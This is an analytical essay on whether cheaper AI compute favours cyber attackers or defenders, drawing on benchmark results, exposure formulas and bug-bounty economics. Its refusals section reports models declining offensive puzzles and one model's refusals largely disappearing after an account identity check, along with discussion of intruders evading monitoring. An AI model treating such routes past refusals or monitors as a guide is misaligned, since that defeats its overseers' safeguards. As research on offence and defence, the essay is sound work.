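AISI illustrates its advice to testers with a model that succeeds 5% of the time on 2 million tokens and 30% of the time on 50 million. The short runs use an average of 40 million tokens per success. The long runs use about 167 million, or somewhat less if successful runs stop early. A criminal who will take any victim therefore does better with short attempts on many targets, moving on when an attempt fails. A spy who wants to break into one particular company needs the long runs. A defender who wants to find whatever that spy would find needs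 them too, and for every system.

### Attack and defence at the same prices

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested attack and defence with the same agent software and measured both budgets in dollars. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag puzzles from hacking competitions. Each model tried each puzzle three times, for 117 runs per model.

The defensive test was Boss of the SOC, a competition based on the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intruders. It has 31 scored questions about two incidents at an invented company: a defaced website and an infection with ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays. The agent searches the company's activity logs and can pay for a few outside look-ups. After a wrong answer, it gets a hint, which lowers its score. Each model again tried every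 question three times, making 93 runs per model.

The open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash showed the sharpest contrast between the puzzles and the logs. It solved 76.1% of the puzzles with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On the logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9% of the available points. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack performance improves with extra compute, while investigation depends more on disciplined searching than on budget size.

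The extra attack successes weren't cheap. The first 89 successful runs cost DeepSeek v4 Flash a total of $30.43, failures included, or about $0.34 each. Raising the limit added $18.45 to the bill and produced 12 more, at about $1.54 each. (The paper's own costs per solved puzzle are about three times too high, because it divides the bill for all three rounds by the average number solved in one. Opus 4.8's bill of $94.58 would otherwise mean $2.43 per attempt, which is over its $2.10 limit.)

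### Whether defence really gains less

The DeepSeek comparison for logs starts at $2.10, where the one for puzzles stops, so returns could have shrunk more before the log comparison began.

The higher limit did not lead to more spending. The investigation run cost $43.50 under the $2.10 limit and $39.29 under the $4.20 limit, an average of less than fifty cents per question each time. In the first run, the model earned all its points on attempts that cost less than $0.80. A separate cap of 250 messages ended 8 of the 93 attempts in the first run and 14 in the second, so on some questions the agent ran out of messages before it ran out of money. Because the agent left the extra money unspent, the experiment can't show what it would have achieved by spending more.

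Kassianik and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using roughly the same spending range for both tasks. From finished runs, they counted only the successes that had cost $0.80 or less, then compared that score with the score at the full $2.10 limit. The table shows their results for the three models with usable figures on both tests. The "gap closed" columns, calculated here from their figures, show how much of the gap between the $0.80 score and a perfect score the extra spending closed.

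| Model | Attack puzzles, $0.80 to full limit | Gap closed | Log investigation, $0.80 to full limit | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.1% | 31% | 74.1% to 81.0% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 42% | 91.3% to 93.9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.4% | 43% | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 gained more points on defence than on attack. Opus 4.8 gained far more on attack, but it had little left to gain on defence, where it already earned over 90% of the investigation points for $0.80. After adjusting for how close each model was to the maximum score, the gains for these two models are only modestly larger on attack. DeepSeek v4 Flash is the only clear case of a model that succeeded at more attacks with a larger budget but did no better on defence. DeepSeek v4 Pro rose from 73.8% to 77.8% on the logs, but its attack run was limited to $0.75, so the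 effect of a larger attack budget is unknown.

Another weakness of the defence scores is that the competition dates from 2017 and its answers are public. When Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions without the logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, probably because the answers were in their training data. If a model has memorised an answer, a bigger budget can't improve it. But memorisation doesn't fully explain the scores, because GPT-5.6 Terra earned 18.4% without the logs and 92.1% with them.

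Investigation is also only part of defenders' work. Much of the rest is looking for flaws in their own software before somebody else finds them, and the attack puzzles are the better guide to how agents do at that. The skill is largely the same, so a defender who uses more tokens should see a similar curve. The two tests therefore don't show separately how much attackers and defenders gain from larger budgets.

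### Refusals

A larger budget made no difference for some models on the attack puzzles, because the model or its provider's filter refused the work. Claude Fable 5 declined all 117 runs before taking any action. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 106, and the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, declined 39 and 10. GPT-5.5 declined seven, Opus 4.8 declined five, and DeepSeek v4 Flash declined none.

Models rarely refused during the log investigation. Fable 5 declined at some point in 5 of 93 runs and Opus 4.8 in 2, while the GPT and DeepSeek models never did. AISI also saw few refusals in its own tests of open-weight models, where DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but too rarely to affect the testing much.

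Whether a model refuses a request can depend on who is asking. After the researchers' account passed an identity check at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the attack puzzles rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the check alone. Something else may have changed, because the model's investigation score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between the same two sets of runs. Refusals may favour defenders if honest users can get past them and criminals can't, but only while criminals lack a comparable open-weight model.

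### Repairs that must not break anything

Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, and agents do noticeably worse at this. Huang and colleagues built CyberChainBench from 541 real thefts involving smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agent works on a copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time of the theft. It has three separate tasks: locate the flaw and name its type, exploit it, and patch it.

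GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. An exploit attempt cost $2.39 on average and a patch attempt $2.31, so the same money went nearly twice as far on attack. (Huang and colleagues call 23.4% the best patching score, although one of their tables gives the older GPT-5.2 24.5% and another gives it 17.5%.)

These percentages measure different things. The exploitation score is the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent took, while a patch either passes or fails. The tests also use different cases, 200 for exploitation but only 94 for patching, because the owners of most smart contracts can't change them once they are running. For exploitation, Huang and colleagues told the agent which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had, which an attacker would normally have to find out. Agents got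 the most help with patching, where they also received a record of the original attack, but they still scored lowest on it.

GPT-5.5 scored lower on patching than on exploitation because a patch has to stop the theft and still let honest customers carry on as before. Its patches stopped the theft in 47.9% of cases, slightly more than its exploitation score, but only 23.4% met both requirements. The gap was most extreme for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose patches stopped 98.9% of the thefts but met both requirements in 1.1% of cases, presumably because they blocked nearly everybody. It was also the most expensive model on this task, at $21.86 per case. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the budget for a given model, so their results show how hard each task is at roughly today's prices, but not how fast patching would improve with more money.

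The same drop appears in an earlier study, *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on a commercial hacking-practice site. Each match lasted 15 minutes. Both teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

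Of the 46 defending agents, 54.3% repaired at least one flaw, while 28.3% of the attacking agents got into the other team's machine. Several defenders broke their own services, often by changing settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. Only 23.9% repaired a flaw and kept everything running throughout, which is lower than the attackers' success rate, and only 15.2% also kept the attacker out.

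Balassone and colleagues present this as a counterpoint to the claim that AI favours attackers, but it's weak evidence either way. With 46 teams, the result for defenders who kept their services running is compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack, so it doesn't show that the two sides were equal. Defenders' original lead also came partly from the scoring. They had the administrator's password and got credit for fixing any one flaw, even if the attacker came in through another, while attackers started with only the machine's address. Humans had to redirect the agents at times, and the model is now well out of date.

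Requiring defenders to keep services running cut their success rate by more than half in one study, from 54.3% to 23.9%. In CyberChainBench, the same requirement cut GPT-5.5's success rate by about half, from 47.9% to 23.4%. The two studies used different models, software and rules. Neither required attackers to keep services running.

### Why an automatic check matters

A patch is harder to judge than an exploit, so an agent can gain less from extra tokens when it writes patches. Suppose each try at a task has an independent 10% chance of being right. If a program checks every try, the agent can continue until one passes, which gives it an 88% chance of success within 20 tries. Without a check, the agent has to choose one of its 20 answers, and if it can't tell good answers from bad, its chance of success is still 10%.

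McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect on five benchmarks outside security. Models could submit as many answers as they liked, and in half the runs the tester told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated tries added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3 figure is too high, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, including answers the model later replaced. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it.

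The signal made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks. Two of them, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, let the model run code, so it could check much of its work without the signal. AISI likewise concludes from its wider set of tests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or missing.

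In most attack tasks, the result itself shows whether the attack worked. An agent can tell whether it has the hidden text, and a thief can see whether the money has arrived. Defenders can only partly check a patch. Replaying the known attack shows whether that attack still works, but another version might get through, and the available tests may not cover everything customers do with the program. The findings of an investigation are even harder to check. If an agent reports that an intruder touched only three machines, no program can confirm that the intruder didn't touch others.

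This explains only part of what Kassianik and colleagues found, because their log questions did include a kind of check. The agent got a hint after each wrong answer, which also told it that the answer was wrong. Real investigators don't get such hints, so extra tokens may help less in their work than they did in the competition.

Attackers may face more risk outside the laboratory when they check whether an attack works. In The Last Ones, setting off an alarm had no consequences for an agent, so it could fail as often as its budget allowed. On a monitored network, a failed attempt can expose the attacker, so 20 attempts are far riskier than one. Defenders looking for flaws in their own software avoid this risk because they can test every suspected exploit on a private copy as often as they like, with results as clear as an attacker would get.

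## When attackers and defenders search the same software

A flaw is no longer useful to an attacker once the defender has repaired it. Both sides therefore care about the number of exposed flaws, which are those the attacker has found and the defender hasn't repaired. Cheaper searching can raise this number by helping the attacker find more flaws, or lower it by helping the defender find and repair more. The net effect depends on how far each side's search has already progressed.

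### More searching on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more. In one of their examples, a land war, a country with few troops on a long border leaves gaps, and an invader can mass its forces at one of them. If both armies grow, the invader at first breaks through in greater strength. But the border has a fixed length, so the defender eventually fills the gaps, and from then on larger armies favour defence.

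Their model of software attacks works the same way. It counts zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them on average, until none are left. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The attacker's expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. In a system with ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when each side spends one unit, 2.5 when each spends five, 1.6 when each spends eight and none when each spends ten. Each zero-day also takes many more finds as the defender gets close to finding every flaw. To expect one, the attacker must find two flaws if the defender has found five of the ten, but all ten if the defender has found nine.

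Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number found is proportional to effort until none are left. They report that the pattern still holds if the two sides' discoveries overlap or if the returns to effort shrink. They also treat a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which leaves out the time needed to repair it.

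Defence gains the late advantage only if the defender can cover nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, because enough interceptors to block every path would collide with each other. In that case, more missiles on both sides would keep favouring attack. They call the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They think the long run would decisively favour defence if the tools let defenders find large majorities of their flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones.

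### Ten equally hard flaws

Real searches thin out gradually instead of finding flaws at a steady pace until they run dry. An illustrative model can allow for this by giving each flaw a rate r at which a unit of effort finds it. After effort d, the chance that the defender has missed the flaw is e^(−rd). After effort a, the chance that the attacker has found it is 1 − e^(−ra). If the two searches are independent, the flaw is exposed with probability

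e^(−rd) × (1 − e^(−ra)).

When both sides put in the same effort x, this probability peaks at rx = ln 2, or about 0.69. At that point each side has a 50% chance of having found the flaw, and the flaw has a 25% chance of being exposed. The table applies the formula to a program with ten flaws, all equally hard to find.

| Effort by each side (rx) | Chance that one side has found a given flaw | Expected exposed flaws | Chance of at least one exposed flaw |
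|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.86 | 59% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.07 | 6.5% |

If both sides keep their budgets fixed and the price of searching falls sevenfold, the chance that the attacker has a vulnerability to exploit rises from 59% to 94%. A second sevenfold fall cuts that chance to about 7%. If security searches get cheaper at the five- to tenfold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for other tasks, the two falls together would take about two years.

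A defender who puts more effort into searching than the attacker lowers the peak chance of at least one exposed flaw. Even with ten times the attacker's effort, though, that chance still rises to about 30% before it falls.

### Flaws of every difficulty

In most programs, flaws vary widely in difficulty, so the logarithmic law is a better guide. Call the number of new flaws that each doubling of the search adds k. The exposed flaws are the ones that the two searches find together, minus the ones that the defender's search finds alone. Under the logarithmic law, that difference is

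k × log₂(1 + a/d).

The formula depends only on the ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's. If both put in the same effort, k flaws are exposed, and a tenfold fall in the price of compute for both leaves that number unchanged.

Each flaw still follows the first model's rise and fall, but at a different time. As the searches grow, the defender fixes the easier flaws while the attacker begins to reach harder ones. For the six hypothetical flaws that illustrated the discovery curve, each ten times harder to hit than the last, the expected number of exposed flaws is 0.33 if both sides make a thousand tries. At ten million tries each, it is still 0.32. It drops to 0.23 at 100 million, where the searches reach the hardest flaw, and to practically nothing at a billion. The late advantage for defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe therefore arrives only when no harder flaws remain.

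As with Anderson's K/t rule, most of the danger from a price fall comes before the defender catches up. If search becomes ten times cheaper for the attacker alone, the number of exposed flaws rises from k to 3.5k. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which models flaws as a queue, reaches a similar result. If AI speeds up both sides fourfold, the typical number of open flaws doesn't change, but if it speeds up only attackers, the number grows substantially.

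In Böhme and Falk's Google example, where k is about 0.75, the formula implies that a defender has to put in about ten times the attacker's effort to cut the chance of any exposed flaw from 53% to 10%.

### Separate systems and shared software

So far the defender has had one program to look after. If it divides its effort evenly over N separate programs, each gets d/N, and an attacker who concentrates on one of them can expect

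k × log₂(1 + Na/d)

exposed flaws in it. For a company with 400 programs and the same total budget as its attacker, that comes to 8.6k, compared with k for a single program. To get back to k, the company would need 400 times the attacker's budget.

This is the serious problem for defenders that Withers describes. But N doesn't change when prices fall, so if both sides keep their budgets fixed, the company ends up exactly as far behind as before. Coverage explains why defenders start at a disadvantage. Showing that cheaper compute makes the disadvantage worse requires another assumption, such as that attackers spend more when prices fall or get the new tools first.

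Sharing software can give defenders the advantage, because they can pool what they spend on finding flaws. Suppose each of the 5,000 dental practices spends $20 a year searching its booking program for flaws, and an attacker spends $10,000. If every practice had its own program, the attacker could expect about 9k exposed flaws in whichever one it picked. If they all use the same program and pool their money, they spend $100,000 on the search, and the expected number falls to 0.14k. A single search and patch then serve every practice that installs the patch.

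A shared program is also a more valuable target, since one exposed flaw gives attackers access to all 5,000 practices. If attackers raised their spending 5,000-fold in response, the number of exposed flaws would return to 9k, and each would be far more damaging. The practices gain from sharing only if attackers' spending grows more slowly than the pool of defenders.

### Security as proof of work

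Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that defenders must spend more tokens than their attackers. He was comparing security to proof of work, the system in which computers compete to find a number that passes a test, used by cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. No method works better than guessing, so whoever makes the most guesses wins most often.

His first premise is that finding an exploit is a search with a clear goal and an automatic check, which makes it well suited to heavy spending on tokens. The second is that, in AISI's first results, Mythos Preview and the other models showed no diminishing returns up to 100 million tokens. The third is that cheaper inference won't reduce the defender's bill, because attackers can buy more tokens too, and how much they will spend depends on the market value of an exploit.

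Breunig therefore advises companies to keep using widely shared open-source code, since all the firms that depend on it can pay to secure it, though he grants that it also attracts more attackers. He also expects software teams to follow writing and reviewing code with a hardening phase, in which AI agents look for exploits until the budget runs out.

The point about prices and the advice about shared code both agree with the ratio formula. AISI's later data weaken the second premise, because they show the newer Mythos Preview levelling off before 100 million tokens. Those data also come from breaking into a test network, which is a different task from finding unknown flaws in a program. The formula also has no threshold at which the bigger spender wins. A defender who spends twice as much as the attacker still leaves 0.58k flaws exposed, compared with k at equal spending.

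Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, thinks the analogy with cryptocurrency mining is wrong. With enough guesses, a computer is certain to find a number that passes the cryptocurrency's test, but a model that keeps rereading the same code eventually runs out of different lines of thought. After that, he argues, the limit is the model's intelligence, and extra runs add nothing. His example is a flaw in how the OpenBSD operating system handles network traffic, which appears only when several facts that look harmless on their own are put together. He says that weak models sometimes name one of these facts, but only because it resembles a familiar kind of mistake, and that they would never understand the whole flaw. He expects the winners to be those with "better models, and faster access".

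In the exposure formula, Sanfilippo's claim means that r is zero for some pairs of flaw and model. If the defender's model can't find a flaw, e^(−rd) stays at 1 however large d gets. An attacker with a better model then faces no competition for that flaw.

### Tokens, ability and method

Two experiments bear on the disagreement. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws that public evidence links to Mythos, including Sanfilippo's OpenBSD example. Each model tried each flaw three times. The models identified the right flaw in only 6 of the 54 attempts, and in none of the nine on the OpenBSD flaw.

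The results cluster as Sanfilippo would predict. The best model found one flaw in all three attempts and another in two, but never found the assigned flaw in the other four tasks. Still, nine failures don't prove that a model will always fail, since a model with a 28% chance of success on each attempt would fail nine times in a row about one time in twenty. The attempts were also short, limited to 15 minutes per stage. The paper is inconsistent about which model versions were tested, so it isn't good evidence about any particular model.

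In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with cheaper models. They work for AISLE, a company whose AI analyser finds flaws in open-source software, and they took the test's 95 flaws from its own public record. Ten models each scanned the relevant files four times. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the flaws. Using more tokens to scan four times instead of once added roughly 12 to 20 flaws per model.

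Using different models helped more than repeating scans with one model. One scan from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four scans by Luna. Twelve scans divided among three cheap models found 70 for $66, about half the cost of Luna's four scans. With a briefing on each component, the ten models together found 84 flaws in 40 scans. All of them missed the other 11, and nobody knows whether 400 scans would have found those. Nine of the 11 were in C, a language common in operating systems and networking software.

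In both tests, the models were told which files to look in, which removes much of the work of a real search. AISLE's list contains only flaws that an AI system has already found, so it can't show how many flaws no model can find.

Better methods can matter as much as better models. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that an Arizona State University team used older GPT models to search the Linux kernel for flaws. The team found around 300 at first, about 600 after organising the models' work better, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. Mythos had reportedly found 479. These counts don't account for severity, but they suggest that the ceiling Sanfilippo describes depends on the method as well as the model.

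PentesterLab (2026) reports a smaller example involving phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent ran for almost 12 hours and used 60 million tokens without finding a particular unpublished flaw. A small model on a local machine found it every time, because its software made it go through the program file by file. One flaw is only anecdotal evidence, but it shows that a large token budget helps little if the agent never examines the code containing the flaw.

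Together, these results support a narrower version of Breunig's argument. The ratio of the two sides' spending matters for flaws that both sides' tools can find. A new model or method makes more flaws detectable, and the side that has it first can find those flaws before the other side does, even with a small budget.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The formulas so far assume that attackers and defenders search independently. Anderson assumed the same when he wrote that Brian was unlikely to find Paddy's bug, and so did Rescorla in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* He argues that finding and repairing a flaw prevents attacks only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same one, which will hardly ever happen if there are a huge number of flaws and people find them at random. But publishing the flaw along with the patch tells every attacker about it.

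Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* examines how often people independently find the same software flaw. He went through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and asked the people credited whether they had worked separately. Of 182 flaws with a named finder, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders before Microsoft released the patch. That is a minimum, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone, and most patches took only a few months. He suggests that rediscovery happens partly because people use similar tools and look for more examples of a newly discovered type of mistake.

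AI seems to have made it more common for different people to find the same bug. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba estimates that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are now reported more than once. He was replying to a Red Hat engineer who had seen several groups using AI report the same flaw while its details were still secret. These reports all come from honest finders, so they are only indirect evidence of what attackers find.

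Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to have this effect, and calculated that it would favour defence. Figures from Simecek and colleagues allow a rough estimate of its size. One scan by a typical model in their test misses about 64% of the flaws, so if the attacker's finds were unrelated to the defender's, the defender would miss 64% of what the attacker found. But when both run one scan with the same model, the defender misses only 23 to 30% of the attacker's finds. Part of the overlap between their finds exists because some flaws are easy for everybody to find, which the logarithmic law already takes into account.

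The overlap between searches can be greater on simpler code. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran models five times on small JavaScript programs, using the findings of Snyk's own scanner as the reference. Of the 158 reference flaws that models found at least once, they found 134 in all five runs.

Different models miss different flaws. An attacker who knows this will avoid the tools that defenders use, because the attacker gains more from an unusual model or method than from another run of a popular one. For the same reason, a defender gains more from scanning with a second model than from scanning again with the first.

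### Whether one flaw is enough

An exposed flaw is dangerous only if an attacker can use it. Defenders must find and patch every flaw to guarantee security, a common view repeated in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But an attacker with one flaw won't necessarily succeed, because in many attacks the flaw provides only initial access.

Suppose a security team is watching a network like AISI's The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps. If each step carries a 5% chance of detection and the team stops any intruder it detects, the chance of completing the attack is 0.95³², or 19%. The defender has the easier task here because one detection at any step is enough.

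Small changes in the chance of detection at each step make a large difference over so many steps. If cheap AI monitoring doubles that chance from 5% to 10%, only 3% of intruders get through. If AI instead helps intruders hide and halves the chance to 2.5%, 44% get through. Defenders could gain a good deal from cheap inference here, since they can run AI monitoring on every log, all the time.

The calculation assumes that detection at each step is independent, which may well be false. An intruder who can avoid the monitoring at one step can perhaps avoid it at all of them. In the extreme case, 5% of intruders would set off an alarm at every step and the rest at none, so 95% would get through, even though the average chance of detection per step is still 5%. A network is close to this case when a single monitor covers every machine and has been switched off.

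Attackers can also weaken the defence by making many cheap attempts. At 19% per attempt, ten attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, if an attacker who is caught loses only compute. The chance is much lower if the defender responds to the first detection by repairing the flaw that let the intruder in. Some attacks also take only one or two steps. A thief may drain a faulty smart contract before any alarm could help, so one flaw is often enough for that kind of target.

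### Whether the stock of flaws runs down

Defenders gain in the long run only if searching eventually leaves few flaws to find. Rescorla tested this by checking whether discoveries became rarer as software aged, using 1,391 flaws in popular programs from a public register. He found no clear decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. By his most favourable estimate, it took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws, but his data were also consistent with no reduction in the number left to find.

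His dates were rough, because the register often didn't record when a flaw had entered the code. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, dated 140 flaws in OpenBSD by going through old versions of its code. People reported 58 of the flaws already present in May 1998 during the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 during the second, a statistically significant fall. Finding half of these flaws still took at least 2.6 years, even though OpenBSD's developers have long put security first.

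Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only a logarithmic one fitted acceptably. From it they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. That percentage is hard to interpret, because a logarithmic curve never levels off and so gives no total number of flaws. The model's daily rates are more informative. If the curve continued, people would need about 16 more years to find as many original flaws as they already had. The study couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline in the discovery rate may reflect fading interest.

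The number of flaws fixed rose again in 2026. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, compared with 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web. WeLiveSecurity gives Microsoft's monthly counts as 169 in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, though only 208 of June's were in Microsoft's own products. Better tools would cause a surge like this whether there were few flaws left to find or a practically endless supply.

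HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains that repairing one flaw makes a program noticeably safer if it has only a few, but not if it has 6,000. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, argues that people long assumed flaws were rare because their tools found them slowly. It cites Firefox, where Claude Opus 4.6 scanned about 6,000 files in two weeks and produced 112 reports, 22 of which Mozilla confirmed as vulnerabilities.

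Repeat finds are a better guide than totals to the share of flaws already found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. If many are marked, the lake can't hold many more. Similarly, if a third of the flaws reported in Samba are reported more than once, and all flaws are equally easy to find, people have found about half of those within reach of their tools. The true share is probably lower if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because the easy ones produce most of the repeats. It could also be higher, because patching a flaw stops further reports of it and so hides some repeats. The estimate is very rough, since its only input is a developer's impression, but in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the attacker's advantage is greatest at half.

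So far, the surge in flaws found hasn't produced a matching surge in known attacks. The security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws, CyberScoop reports. But the count includes only flaws that were made public, so it misses any that attackers found first and kept to themselves.

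### What new code adds

Even a complete search of today's software would go out of date as programmers write more code. By the end of Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, the original code had 8.6 reported flaws per million lines. Code added in the next version had 33 per million, partly because it included security tools that attract extra scrutiny, while code added in some later versions had no reported flaws. Ozment and Schechter couldn't establish that larger additions brought more flaws, because so few versions were old enough to compare.

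AI now writes much of the new code. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model has its own coding patterns, which lead to the same flaws in quite different kinds of application. This could give defenders the disadvantages of both shared and separate software. As with shared software, an attacker who learns one model's patterns has a head start on every program it wrote. But each owner has to repair their own copy of the flaw, because no single patch covers them all.

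AI can also check new code before anyone uses it. WeLiveSecurity describes a hopeful outcome in which developers do this routinely, until discoveries slow down and come mainly from improved models, but concedes that this may be misplaced optimism. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that one AI system in a US government competition found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. Planted flaws may be easier to find and fix than real ones. If the figures carried over to real software, an attacker with the same system could find the 16% of flaws that it had found but not patched.

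The exposure model's result is different for new flaws than for a fixed stock. If attackers and defenders both search continuously, the chance that the attacker finds a new flaw first is a/(a + d), which doesn't change when the price of searching falls equally for both. But the average time until the defender also finds the flaw is 1/(rd), which shrinks as searching gets cheaper. If searching becomes ten times cheaper for both, the attacker finds the flaw first just as often, but an average lead of 100 days falls to ten.

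Repair capacity limits this gain. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation where new hidden flaws keep appearing and staff can repair only so many at a time. In that model, finding flaws faster lengthens the queue of known, unrepaired flaws, and staff get worse at sorting them as they become overloaded. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds attackers who draw in more attackers the longer a flaw stays open. In that model, the expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders can find flaws and the rate at which they can patch them.

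## Bug bounties and the rewards for finding a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software can use it, sell it or report it. Companies offer bug bounties to make reporting worthwhile. The company publishes a list of products and rewards, outsiders known as bounty hunters search for flaws, and the company's staff check their reports. The first person to report a real flaw normally gets the money, and anyone who reports it later gets nothing. The company therefore pays only for results, and the bounty hunters bear the cost of every search that finds nothing.

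Rewards depend on how severe the flaw is and how important the software is. Google's programme for its own open-source projects offers between $100 and $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Curl used to pay roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to Stenberg's post *curl bug-bounty stats*. The Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund, paid for these rewards. By the time of that post, hunters had sent 477 reports, the team had confirmed 73 of them, and the rewards totalled $84,260, an average of about $177 per report sent.

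### The smallest prize worth searching for

Smart contracts are a good place to compare the rewards for stealing and reporting, because anyone can see how much money a contract holds. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an AI agent that looks for a flaw in a contract and tries to exploit it on a copy of the blockchain. They tested it on 36 real thefts from April 2021 to April 2025. Six models tried each case twice, with up to five test attacks per run. The 432 runs cost $335.38.

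At least one run succeeded in 26 of the 36 cases. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 39 of its 72 runs, or 54%, at an average cost of $3.59 per run. The cheaper o3 succeeded in 31 runs, at an average of $0.35 per run. Each success therefore cost $6.63 with o3-pro and $0.81 with o3. o3-pro solved 23 of the cases and o3 solved 19, but o3-pro's total bill was about ten times as large.

The agent's best simulated thefts totaled $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million came from a single contract. When Gervais and Zhou deleted the code inside that contract's functions, o3-pro could still describe the flaw, so its training data must have included information about the theft. The costs and success rates are more useful than the total.

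Gervais and Zhou then worked out the break-even value, the smallest prize at which a search pays for itself on average. Let c be the cost of scanning one contract, ρ the share of contracts with a flaw worth exploiting, and V the money a thief could take from a flawed one. They assume that an attacker and a bounty hunter use the same agent, so each has a 50% chance of reaching the flaw first. The attacker's average profit per scan is

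ρV/2 − c,

which is zero when V = 2c/ρ. With c = $3 and ρ = 0.1%, the attacker breaks even at $6,000.

The bounty hunter runs the same race but receives only a fraction b of the money at risk, V. The hunter's average profit is ρbV/2 − c, which is zero when V = 2c/(bρ). With a typical bounty of 10%, the hunter breaks even when $60,000 is at risk.

This tenfold gap comes entirely from b. A hunter who reports a flaw in a $60,000 contract collects $6,000, the prize at which the attacker breaks even. The table extends the calculation to cheaper scans and a larger bounty, and adds an owner who scans the contract before releasing it.

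| Cost of one scan | Attacker | Hunter, 10% bounty | Hunter, 50% bounty | Owner, before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| $0.30 | $600 | $6,000 | $1,200 | $300 |
| $0.03 | $60 | $600 | $120 | $30 |

Cheaper scans lower every threshold by the same proportion, but they change which contracts are at risk. On these assumptions, a mid-sized contract holding $20,000 is worth an attacker's time but not a bounty hunter's when a scan costs $3. At $0.30 a scan, it is worth the hunter's time too. A small contract holding $2,000 is worth neither's time at $3, but becomes worth the attacker's at $0.30.

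### Owners and bounty hunters

Gervais and Zhou call the bounty hunters "defenders" and warn that defensive scanning could become economically unsustainable. But an owner that scans its own contract saves the whole loss, while a bounty hunter earns only a tenth of it. If the owner is racing the same attacker, its threshold is $6,000, the same as the attacker's. If it scans before release, there is no race, and its threshold falls to c/ρ, or $3,000.

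This calculation assumes that a thief would eventually have found the flaw. If the owner thinks the chance of that is only 50%, its threshold before release rises back to $6,000. The calculation also assumes that the owner cares about the loss. Much of the money in a contract can belong to customers, and an owner who expects them to bear the loss has less reason to pay for a scan, like the dentist whose patients suffer from a leaked file.

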